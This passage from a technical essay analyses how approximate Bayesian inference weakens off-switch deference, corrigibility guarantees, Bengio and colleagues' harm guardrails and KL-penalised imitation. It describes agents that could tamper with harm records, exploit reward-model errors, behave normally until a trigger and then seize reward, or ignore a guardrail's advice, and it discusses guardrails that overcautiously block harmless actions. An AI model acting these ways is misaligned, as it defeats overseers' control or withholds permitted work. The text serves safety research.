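Overconfidence also weakens a robot's reason to let people stop it. In the earlier off-switch example, an action was worth 2 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and deferring to a rational human beat acting by 0.4. If the robot instead gives the good case probability $p$, acting is worth $3p-1$ and deferring is worth $2p$. Deferring is therefore better by $1-p$, which shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain that the action is good.

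If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$, the advantage becomes $1-p-\varepsilon(1+p)$. The robot then defers only while $\varepsilon$ is below $(1-p)/(1+p)$.

| Probability that the action is good | Advantage of deferring to a rational human | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
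| 1 | 0 | 0% |

Suppose the exact probability is 0.6 and the human errs 10% of the time. Deferring is then better by 0.24. A robot whose approximate posterior is 0.9 calculates that deferring is worse by 0.09, so it acts and gives up the 0.24. It would defer at any estimate below 0.818, so this decision tolerates an overestimate of almost 0.22. The tolerance is much smaller when the harm is rare and large. If the bad case is worth −1,000 and has probability 0.001, deferring to a rational human is better by 1, but underestimating that probability by 0.001 removes the whole advantage.

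Penalties for communication have a similar effect to human error. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if sending a message carries any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human. They conclude that people who value their supervisory role should not penalise the robot for messaging them. The 0.1 deducted for asking in the tea example is such a penalty.

A designer can instead reward deference directly, so that it depends less on the posterior. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent separate utilities for deferring, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights on these utilities ensure that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. For a single decision, the probability that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies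 or does something irreversible is at most

$$C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned total utility, $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, and $C$ is the sum of the reciprocals of three safety margins set by the weights. With margins of 20, 20 and 10, $C$ is 0.2, and if both errors are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 1%. Scaling up the weights doesn't help, because doubling all of them halves $C$ but also doubles both errors.

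The theorem for repeated decisions is much weaker, because its conditions exclude agents that care much about the future. Let $\gamma$ be the factor by which the agent discounts utility for each round of delay. The theorem requires every margin to exceed $2\gamma B_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the largest total utility the weights allow in one round. One of the margins is at most the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, and the other conditions make $B_{\max}$ more than 4.5 times that weight, so the requirement can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 0.1. The bound on the failure probability also includes a factor that is multiplied by more than $1/\gamma$ each round. After ten rounds this factor exceeds a billion, so a guarantee over that many rounds would need extremely small errors.

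### Accurate on average

The abstract of Nayebi's paper describes the learned utilities as accurate to a given mean-squared error, but the theorems assume a limit on the error for every possible history. A small mean-squared error does not guarantee such a limit. A utility model that is exact on 9,999 histories out of 10,000 and wrong by 1 on the last has a mean-squared error of 0.0001. An agent that searches for high-scoring histories may find the one where the model is wrong.

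Searching tends to select overestimated actions even when the estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler described this effect in 2006 and named it the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains it with Jensen's inequality, which also underlies the off-switch result. If $\hat V(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a\hat V(a)\big]\ge\max_a\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(a)\big]$$

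Suppose 100 actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will average about 2.5, or about 3.9 with 10,000 actions. If the errors are larger for unfamiliar actions, the learner will tend to choose an unfamiliar one.

An exact Bayesian learner doesn't expect this disappointment, because its estimates already account for all its evidence and choosing an action adds none. The curse returns when approximation errors differ between actions. A uniform bound on the error limits the curse, because no action can then be overestimated by more than $eR$, however many the learner considers.

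*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes overestimating the winner's value from regret, which is the value lost by picking the wrong option. It shows that the best correction depends on which of the two the decision-maker wants to reduce. A learner that overestimates all its actions equally still picks the best of them, so it has no regret in choosing among them. But because it estimates the value of asking a person separately, it may act when it should ask.

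The damage a search does also depends on how often very large errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study language models trained to maximise a learned reward, with a penalty for departing from the original model. If the errors in the reward are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare, relaxing the penalty can raise true utility without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies obtain arbitrarily high estimated reward while being no more useful than the original model. Such a policy can keep the penalty small by behaving normally almost all the time and only occasionally producing an output whose reward is hugely overestimated. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be, since heavy tails are common in real-world applications.

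An agent's choices also change which cases arise. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) measures how far an agent's behaviour moves from the data used to train its reward model, and shows that this shift can amplify the model's error. The underlying inequality is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}|\text{error}|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\text{error}^2]}$$

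where $w$ is how many times more often a case arises under the agent's behaviour than in the old data. Take the model that was wrong by 1 on one history in 10,000. The second square root is 0.01. If the agent now always brings about that history, the first is 100, and the limit on the average error is 1, which is the error the agent actually meets. For a case that never occurred in the old data, the inequality gives no limit at all.

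### What each kind of approximation allows

| What the learner knows about its error | What it can justify now | What it cannot justify |
|---|---|---|
| A certified limit for the current posterior | Any action whose estimated advantage exceeds the margin | A choice between actions closer than the margin |
| A limit that holds in most cases | A forecast of how often it will be wrong | Trust in one action selected by a search |
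| Rising lower bounds on the risk of harm | Rejecting an action once a bound passes the threshold | Approving an action |
| Convergence at an unknown rate | Nothing about the current decision | A margin of any size |

Some programs can compute guaranteed bounds on their error. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, 2022) presents a tool that uses intervals to compute lower and upper bounds on the exact posterior. These bounds have no sampling error, converge to the posterior, and can reveal wrong answers from sampling methods. They may stay wide for a long time in a hard model, but even wide bounds can be enough to make a decision, as they were in the halting construction.

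If the possible harm has no limit, bounds on probabilities are not enough to bound the expected harm, which also depends on the tail of the distribution. For discrete models, *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) also bounds expected values and tails.

The direction of a one-sided bound determines which decisions it can justify. Rising lower bounds on the posterior for tea could justify serving tea but never asking. Similarly, rising lower bounds on a risk can justify rejecting an action but never approving it. The same asymmetry applies to the value functions that Wyeth and Hutter study. Where a program can approximate a policy's value from below, it can confirm that the policy is good enough. Reversing the sign of every reward turns these lower bounds into upper bounds, which can confirm that a policy is too harmful but generally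 cannot confirm that it is safe.

A learner that knows only that its estimate will converge usually cannot test whether it has done so. *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (2010) studies this problem for Markov chain Monte Carlo. It shows that distinguishing a random walk that is close to its limit after $t$ steps from one that is still far away after some fixed multiple of $t$ is coNP-hard, even when the walk is known to converge quickly. A fast general test would therefore give a fast way to confirm that a logic puzzle has no solution, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

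In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in natural language. They assume that, as training continues, the predictor's error falls below a shrinking limit $\delta$ on all but a vanishing share of the questions it will face in use. A user can then leave a margin of $\delta$ around any threshold. They acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some rare questions.

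Those rare questions matter more if a search decides which answers lead to action. Suppose the predictor underestimates the risk of one plan in 1,000, and an agent considers 1,000 plans for each one it carries out. The agent then carries out only a thousandth of the plans the predictor assesses, so the predictor could be wrong about every plan the agent carries out and still meet the accuracy assumption.

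Bengio and colleagues also show that if a system would be safe enough when it screened its outputs with the exact posterior, then a system that uses the predictor instead becomes safe enough as the predictor converges in the limit of training. A user cannot tell from this result when to start trusting the predictor. That requires a value for the computational error $\delta$, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work to measure.

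## Can the risk of harm be bounded with an approximate posterior?

A guardrail is a check that rejects an action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. If the learner's posterior is approximate, the guardrail needs a margin for the error. But even an exact posterior can give a wrong estimate of harm, because it averages over many theories of the world and at most one of them is true. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, warned that people cannot risk a superintelligent AI making confidently wrong predictions about harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, then worked out how to bound the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory that is.

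They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the members vote, the majority can overrule the one who correctly predicts harm. Acting on the highest estimate of harm from any member would be safe, but it would let the least plausible member veto everything. The bounds therefore use the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

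Suppose a learner is thinking of serving tea with almond milk to someone who may have a nut allergy. It has four theories about the person:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The products add up to 0.054, the average risk. A guardrail that compares this average with a threshold of 0.1 approves the drink, even though the drink does harm nine times in ten if D is true.

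### Independent data

The first bound applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail picks the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product of posterior and harm probability and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate. In the table, that theory is C, so the estimate is 0.30 and the guardrail rejects the drink.

With enough independent data, the true theory $\tau^*$ eventually has a higher posterior than any other and keeps it. From then on, if $h(\tau)$ is the probability of harm under theory $\tau$ and $P$ is the posterior,

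$$P(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau)\;\ge\;P(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau)\;\ge\;P(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*)$$

The first inequality holds because $\tau^*$ has the highest posterior, and the second because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product. Dividing by $P(\tau^*)$ gives $h(\tilde\tau)\ge h(\tau^*)$, so the risk under the cautious theory is never lower than the true risk.

The learner can't tell from the theorem when this point has arrived. If D is true, the estimate of 0.30 is far too low, and nothing in the table shows this. Bengio and colleagues note that rates can be derived under extra assumptions, since each observation raises the log-odds of the true theory over a rival by, on average, the KL divergence between them. For the tea-lover and the coffee-lover in the earlier example, the divergence is 0.46 per choice.

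The theorem also needs realizability. In one of their examples, a coin is fair, but the learner gives positive weight only to two theories, that the coin is biased towards heads or that it is equally biased towards tails. The learner's log-odds then follow a random walk. If the biases are 75%, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails after 10,000 tosses is typically about 100, which gives odds of $3^{100}$ to one for whichever theory is ahead. Later tosses will change which theory is ahead infinitely often.

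### A floor under the true theory

An agent's observations are rarely independent draws from a fixed distribution, because its own actions affect what it sees next. For data of any kind, the true theory's posterior may never reach first place, but it is unlikely to fall very far. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\tau^*\mid D_t)\;\ge\;\delta\,P(\tau^*)\quad\text{at every time }t$$

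where $D_t$ is the data up to time $t$ and $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior weight. With $\delta=0.01$, there is at most a 1% chance that the true theory will ever drop below a hundredth of its prior.

The proof follows the reciprocal of the posterior, $W_t=1/P(\tau^*\mid D_t)$. Let $p^*(z)$ be the probability of the next observation $z$ under the true theory, and $m(z)$ the learner's own prediction, averaged over all its theories. Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior of $\tau^*$ by $p^*(z)/m(z)$, so it multiplies $W_t$ by $m(z)/p^*(z)$. Since the observations really come from $\tau^*$, the average of this factor is

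$$\sum_z p^*(z)\,\frac{m(z)}{p^*(z)}=\sum_z m(z)\le1$$

with the sums running over observations that are possible under $\tau^*$. On average, then, $W_t$ never rises. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale.

The tea example shows the cancellation. Suppose the person prefers coffee and the learner starts at even odds, so $W_0=2$. The person picks tea with probability 0.269, which lowers the posterior for coffee to 0.269 and raises $W$ to 3.72. The person picks coffee with probability 0.731, which lowers $W$ to 1.37. The average of $W$ after the choice is $0.269\times3.72+0.731\times1.37=2$, the same as $W_0$.

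By Ville's inequality (1939), a nonnegative process of this kind has at most a $1/k$ chance of ever reaching $k$ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain it with a share price. If the price never rises on average, nobody can profit on average by buying the share and selling when it has grown a hundredfold. The price can therefore grow a hundredfold at most 1% of the time, because otherwise this plan would be profitable. Applying the inequality to $W_t$ gives the floor.

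In general the floor cannot be much higher. Suppose a false theory assigns probability 1 to a particular first observation, the true theory assigns it probability $\delta$, and the two theories agree about everything afterwards. If that observation occurs, which happens with probability $\delta$, the true theory's posterior drops to roughly $\delta$ times its prior and stays there, because later evidence cannot distinguish the two theories.

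### Credible theories

The floor gives a bound on harm once the guardrail considers every theory that might be true. List the theories in order of posterior probability, $p_1\ge p_2\ge\dots$, and keep theory $n$ if

$$p_n\ge\alpha\,(p_1+\dots+p_n)$$

for some cut-off $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta P(\tau^*)$, the floor guarantees that the true theory stays in this credible set at all times, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The highest harm probability in the set is then at least the true one, for every action and at every time.

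In the almond example, a cut-off of 0.1 keeps only A and B and gives a bound of 0.02, which is lower than the average. A cut-off of 0.05 adds C and raises the bound to 0.30. If the four theories began with equal weight and the designer wants $\delta=0.05$, the cut-off must be below $0.05\times0.25=0.0125$, so D stays in and the bound is 0.90. The guarantee covers only this last bound. With a cut-off just under 0.0125, a little more evidence against D would remove it by lowering its posterior to 0.012.

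A designer doesn't know which theory is true and so doesn't know its prior weight. Choosing $\alpha$ therefore means deciding how improbable a true theory the guardrail should cover. Under a universal prior, a theory that takes 20 bits to write down has weight $2^{-20}$, and one that takes 1,000 bits has weight $2^{-1000}$. Covering long theories takes less evidence than these weights suggest, because each observation multiplies the odds. In the tea example, each choice shifts them by a factor of $e$. With $\delta=0.01$, the learner can exclude a rival that starts level with the leading theory after a lead of 19 choices if the cut-off covers 20-bit theories, and 698 if it covers 1,000-bit theories.

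But no amount of evidence can exclude a theory that agrees with the true one on everything observed so far but predicts disaster for an untried action. The "hell" hypothesis that kept AIXI to a fixed policy is an example. If such a theory has enough prior weight to enter the credible set, it stays there and the guardrail blocks the action forever. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as their first open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could reduce it.

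The same persistence is useful when an agent could tamper with the record of harm. Suppose two theories differ only in that the first defines harm as harm that occurs, and the second as harm that the monitoring system records. They make the same predictions while the monitoring works, so data from that period never change the odds between them. If the prior odds are 99 to 1 for the second theory, averaging over the two gives an unrecorded injury only a 0.01 probability of being harm. But with a low enough cut-off, the credible set very probably contains both theories. If the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can reject the agent's initial attempt to tamper, before it produces misleading data.

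### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. There are ten actions, called arms, each described by ten random binary features that the agent can see. A hidden vector of ten binary digits determines which features count towards the reward, so there are 1,024 candidate vectors, all equally likely at first. An arm's reward is the number of those features it has, plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. The agent favours arms with high expected reward but chooses partly at random.

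If a single reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the average reward of the best arm, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. This imitates a user whose profits conflict with safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

The experiment compares four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several rejection thresholds. The first uses the harm probability under the true vector, which a real guardrail wouldn't know. The second uses the posterior average. The third uses the bound for independent data, even though its assumptions fail here, and the fourth uses the bound over credible theories.

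| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True harm probability | near zero at strict thresholds, high at 0.1 | generally above the posterior average at looser thresholds |
| Posterior average | zero at strict thresholds, frequent at looser ones | generally below the cheating guardrail at looser thresholds |
| Credible set, cut-off near 1 | frequent | higher, until early deaths reduce it |
| Credible set, cut-off near 0 | low | low |
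| Bound for independent data | low | low |

With an intermediate cut-off, the credible-set guardrail performs much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A threshold of 0.1 is unsafe even with perfect knowledge, because it applies to each step separately. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be $1-0.9^{25}$, or about 93%.

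The theorem guarantees that the bound holds with a frequency of at least $1-\alpha/P(\tau^*)$. Here each vector has prior weight 1/1,024, so a guarantee of 99% requires a cut-off of about one in 100,000. At larger cut-offs the bound held far more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a guardrail with a large cut-off usually underestimated the risk.

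The experiment has only 1,024 candidates, so a computer can update the posterior exactly. The experiment therefore measures how much is lost by being cautious and does not test the effect of approximation.

### What approximation does to the floor

Bengio and colleagues leave the effect of approximation error as an open problem, but some simple consequences follow from their definitions. Let $Q$ be an approximate posterior whose probabilities sum to 1.

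If $Q$ is within a factor $c$ of the exact posterior for every theory, the floor falls by at most that factor:

$$Q(\tau^*)\ge\frac{P(\tau^*\mid D_t)}{c}\ge\frac{\delta P(\tau^*)}{c}$$

Lowering the cut-off by a factor of $c$ therefore keeps the true theory in the set with the same probability as before. The guardrail becomes somewhat more cautious, because more theories pass. In the 20-bit tea example, if the approximation is within a factor of ten, the lead needed to exclude a rival rises from 19 choices to at most 24.

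An additive error can do much more damage. For a true theory with prior weight $2^{-20}$ and $\delta=0.01$, the floor is

$$0.01\times2^{-20}\approx9.5\times10^{-9}$$

or about 9.5 in a billion. An approximation that is within one in a million of the exact posterior on every event is excellent by most standards, yet its permitted error is a hundred times larger than the floor. It may give the true theory a probability of zero, and then no positive cut-off keeps that theory in the set. Sampling has the same weakness. To have a 99% chance of drawing a theory at the floor even once, a learner would need about 480 million independent samples.

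Small ensembles are even cruder. A designer might train ten models separately and act on the most pessimistic one. If the models behave like independent draws from the posterior, the ensemble will omit theory D in the almond example 82% of the time.

If a guardrail uses the posterior average, an additive error of one in a million moves its estimate by at most one in a million. However, the guarantee about the true theory applies to the maximum over credible theories, not to the average, and a small error can change that maximum abruptly. Suppose the approximation in the almond example moves 0.02 of probability from A to C. The average risk rises by 0.006, but with a cut-off of 0.1, C now enters the credible set and the bound jumps from 0.02 to 0.30. An error in the opposite direction could remove a dangerous theory from the set. This is one reason to take seriously the warning from Bengio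 and colleagues that approximating the credible set, whether by amortized inference or by Monte Carlo methods, is much harder than approximating the posterior.

The set's definition does help in one respect, because it compares a theory only with more probable theories, so the denominator in Bayes' rule cancels. If a learner can compute priors and likelihoods exactly but has found only some of the leading theories, it underestimates the sum on the right-hand side of the test. It therefore keeps every member of the true credible set that it has examined, and perhaps some extra theories, which errs on the side of caution. The search fails only if it never finds a theory that belongs in the set.

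That search may be enormous. The set is always finite, but with a cut-off of 9.5 in a billion and a leading theory at 0.5, the proof that it is finite only limits it to about 73 million members. Estimating probabilities to within a fixed factor is also intractable in the worst case, as Roth's result showed. Bengio and colleagues hope that neural networks can learn to propose cautious theories, for instance by sampling more probable ones more often. They would also like bounds that need only partial explanations, much as a person considering a risky decision imagines a few ways it could go wrong. They add that if a neural network estimates the risk, the agent that proposes actions may learn to find loopholes in the estimate.

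### A predictor with the posterior as its target

Bengio's later work tries to train a network to approximate the posterior itself. It comes from LawZero, a nonprofit developing Scientist AI, its name for a system that predicts without pursuing goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the result as a formal safety case.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio et al., 2026) starts by separating facts from reports. Measurements, executed computations and proofs enter the data as facts, while nearly everything else enters as a record that someone said something. If a person says "I'm fine", the data records that they said so, and the predictor must estimate the probability that they are fine. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating what people say, including when they want to mislead.

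The prior covers causal models written in natural language, mathematics or code, and the paper assumes at least one of them is correct. Training minimises an objective that equals zero only when the predictor matches the Bayesian posterior on every question. The paper requires the objective to have this property but does not give a specific objective that does.

If the predictor converges to the posterior as the paper assumes, a guardrail only has to lower its threshold by the limit on the predictor's error. With a threshold of 0.01 and an error limit of 0.002, it can approve actions with an estimated probability of harm below 0.008. If the error limit is 0.01 or more, it can't approve any action.

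The proposed guardrail, however, blocks an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much compared with withholding it, rather than if the probability of harm exceeds a threshold. For rare harms, a limit on additive error does little to ensure that this increase is estimated accurately. Suppose the exact posterior gives harm a probability of 0.0001 if the system withholds the answer and 0.001 if it releases it. The odds rise about tenfold, a log-odds increase of 2.3. A predictor with an additive error of 0.0009 could give 0.0001 in both cases, and therefore no increase. The paper keeps log-odds finite by treating any probability below a small $\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon$. This also limits the problem, but only once the error is small compared with $\varepsilon$. The Scientist AI guardrail therefore needs something close to multiplicative accuracy, as the credible set did.

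### How often training goes wrong

A predictor on its way to the posterior might pass through dangerous stages. The paper's main theorem bounds how often this happens. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with answering nothing. They group predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss and define two quantities. $R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band under random initialisation. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band. At any training step,

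$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})=\sum_B\Pr(B)\Pr(\text{dangerous}\mid B)\le\sum_B\Pr(B)\,CR=CR$$

where $B$ ranges over the bands. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, training would produce a dangerous predictor at most once in a million runs.

This line is the whole proof, so the theorem is useful only to the extent that there is reason to think $R$ is small and $C$ is moderate. The paper says that neither can be computed directly in practice.

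The argument for a small $R$ is that serious harm requires coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the harm occurs only if it approves 100 damaging replies to each of 100 users. If each error had probability 0.01 and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio and colleagues offer this calculation only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

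Assuming independence is unreliable here because errors in a neural network often share a cause. A predictor that fails to recognise gradual manipulation would fail with every user, so if one in a hundred predictors in a band had this flaw, the fraction of dangerous predictors would be 0.01. According to the paper's appendix, the estimate of rarity can also break down if dangerous errors lie along directions in which the loss barely changes. $R$ is also hard to measure at low losses, because a randomly initialised network almost never has a low loss. Finding many dangerous predictors in a narrow band would refute a claim that $R$ is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

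The argument for a moderate $C$ is that training doesn't reward a predictor for the consequences of its answers, because the predictor learns from a fixed set of data and those consequences never feed back into the same training run. The paper expresses this as a symmetry in which training must treat two futures alike if the prior treats them as interchangeable, and it proves that the exact posterior has this symmetry.

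In one example, a number moves up or down at each step, partly in response to the predictor's forecast. If a predictor with the symmetry pushes the number towards 5 from one side of zero, it must push equally hard towards −5 from the other side, so it cannot steer to 5 from everywhere. It can still hold the number at zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The requirement applies to the training process, so a partly trained predictor may still lack the symmetry. Training could also favour dangerous predictors by accident, if danger were correlated with a property that training rewards.

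### Safe according to the posterior

The parts of the argument have different standing:

| Statement | Standing |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior has no preference among futures that the prior treats alike | proved |
| The predictor approaches the posterior on almost all questions | assumed |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | argued informally |
| Training does not concentrate on them | assumed, with informal support |
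| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most $CR$ | proved, given a finite $C$ |
| A system guarded by the exact posterior would be safe enough | assumed |
| The posterior recognises the hazards that really exist | outside the paper's scope |

The last row matters most for the comparison with the 2024 bound. The theorem measures danger with the posterior, not the true probabilities. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the posterior gives it little weight, and a predictor that matches the posterior counts as safe however much harm it does. The guardrail's estimates of harm are also averages over theories, so even with exact inference, theories that predict no harm can outweigh one that correctly predicts it. The credible-set bound covers the true theory only if that theory had positive prior weight and someone can find the set.

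If the posterior is right about how often each theory is true, then by Markov's inequality the true risk exceeds ten times its average across theories in at most a tenth of cases. A designer who wants protection in nearly all cases could therefore set a low limit on the average risk, though the system would then reject more harmless actions.

The assumption about the exact posterior also matters. If a system guarded by the posterior exceeded the limit on harm, predictors very close to the posterior would probably exceed it too, and $R$ could be near 1 in the lowest band. Small risks can also accumulate. If the effects add up, 1,000 answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.01 multiply the odds of harm by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers, but leave the method for further work.

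They also propose that the guardrail could adjust its threshold using a separate estimator of the computational error, which they have not yet quantified. The estimator would need its own guarantee, particularly for the rare questions where the predictor is overconfident.

### Replies and early tests

Publishing a forecast of harm can change how likely the harm is. The 2026 design therefore asks for an answer that the predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of releasing it. Sometimes several answers qualify, and the code around the predictor then chooses among them by explicit, audited rules. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that a capable system could learn to use such a choice to influence outcomes. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. Announcing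 either 0.1 or 0.9 would make the announced probability correct.

Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that gives the system no discretion. In simple cases the set is an interval between the probability with no forecast and the value that repeated forecasting would reach. If the startup's chance with no forecast were 0.3 and repeated forecasts would drive it down to 0.1, the answer would be the interval from 0.1 to 0.3. For a forecast of harm, a guardrail could compare the top of the interval with its threshold. The method relies on the predicted reaction to each possible answer, so any error in the posterior carries over into the interval.

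*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, which replies to an earlier version of the proposal, objects that conditional probabilities alone cannot reveal what causes what, and that a system that never acts cannot run experiments to find out. A commenter answers that some causal assumptions are easy to supply, such as that causes generally come before their effects. The 2026 paper builds causal models into its prior and requires them to respect the order of events, which partly meets the objection. But where several causal models fit the data equally well, their relative weights depend on the prior, and an average over them may understate the effect of an action nobody has taken. A guardrail that used the credible set would consider all of them. The reply also points out that an honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent to do it. The guardrail would block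 that answer only if its definition of harm covered the result.

The podcast host Wiblin says critics also doubt that the approach would be technically solid in practice and expect it to arrive too late because frontier systems advance quickly and are expensive to match.

*SafePred* (2026) describes a guardrail, without Bayesian bounds, for agents that operate a computer. A language model predicts what an action will lead to, and the agent revises its plan if the predicted risk is high. The guardrail improved safety with models of various sizes, but weaker models often classified reasonable exploration as dangerous, which made their guidance less useful. Poor approximation can therefore make an agent too cautious as well as not cautious enough.

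*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a case in which a reassuring forecast misled an agent. The agent was handling an appeal to restore a removed video, and the guardrail returned a risk score of 0.0 along with advice to come up with a safer action. The agent took the score as proof that it had met all the conditions for filing a dispute, and went ahead with its original plan. The guardrail gave no margin of error for the score, and a low predicted risk does not show that the agent has completed the required steps.

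*AI Safety* (2026) recommends surrounding a Scientist AI predictor with other, partially independent checks. How much these checks add depends on how independent their errors are. Two checks that each miss 1% of dangerous actions will together miss 0.01% if their errors are independent, but 1% if they miss the same actions.

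## Can imitation or asking for help replace exact inference?

A machine that copies a trusted person only has to predict what that person would do, not work out what they want. It therefore avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences. But it can do no more than the person does, so developers often train an imitator first, then train an agent to earn reward while penalising it for straying from the imitator.

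In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied this method with an ideal Bayesian imitator. They found that the penalty can fail to prevent harmful behaviour, and that neither better inference nor more demonstrations solves the problem.

### A small divergence in the wrong direction

The usual penalty is the KL divergence of the agent's policy $\pi$ from the imitator's policy $\beta$, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation:

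$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

If the agent sometimes takes an action that the imitator never takes, this divergence is infinite, so any finite limit rules the action out. Total variation distance would be much less safe. An agent allowed a distance of 0.01 from a perfectly trustworthy policy could put up to 0.01 probability on actions that the policy never takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that only actions that are optimal for the agent's reward would gain probability, which is a problem if the reward is flawed.

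A designer wants the agent's policy $\pi$ to stay close to the trusted person's policy $\tau$, which means a small $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$. Learning from demonstrations instead makes $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\beta)$ small, where $\beta$ is the imitator's policy. That quantity measures how poorly the imitator predicts the person's actions, and it can be tiny even if the imitator gives some probability to actions the person would never take.

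Cohen and colleagues illustrate the gap with a single yes-or-no choice (a Bernoulli variable). Suppose the person never takes a certain action, while the imitator and the agent each take it 1% of the time. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\beta)=-\ln0.99\approx0.01$, so the imitator appears excellent, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=0$, so the agent appears perfectly obedient. But $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ is infinite. Even an agent that always took the action would diverge from the imitator by only $\ln100\approx4.6$.

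### Waiting for something new

A careful imitator has to assign some probability to such actions, because it has seen the person in a limited number of situations. The main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this if the imitator uses the universal prior over programs.

A few extra lines can make any program that models the demonstrator behave exactly as before until some event $E$ happens, and pursue the agent's reward from then on. The two programs make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so no demonstration before then can shift the odds between them. If the extra lines take $\Delta$ bits, the modified programs together keep at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of the posterior. The imitator therefore gives some probability to pursuing reward after $E$, and an agent that does so diverges from the imitator by at most about $\Delta$ bits over the rest of its life.

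After an unprecedented event that is simple to describe, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward and still stays close to the imitator. The limit on its divergence from the imitator depends on the program lengths of the event, the reward function and one number used to search for a good policy. It doesn't depend on the amount of training data, how long the agent acts, or how careful the demonstrators were.

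If $\Delta$ is 30, the switch adds 30 bits of divergence, or about 21 nats, the unit used in the formula above. Averaged over a million actions, this is 0.00002 nats per action, which a designer who monitors the average divergence would hardly notice.

More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so a safe budget can hardly grow. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. They also consider agents that use computable approximations of the imitator. As the approximations improve, the constraint weakens towards the one in the theorem, so getting closer to the Bayesian ideal does not make the agent safer here.

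The theorem shows that a dangerous policy fits within the budget, but not that training would find one. An agent would need considerable planning ability to find one. The theorem matters only where near-maximal reward is harmful, for example because the agent could get it by seizing control of the reward signal.

### The silent teacher

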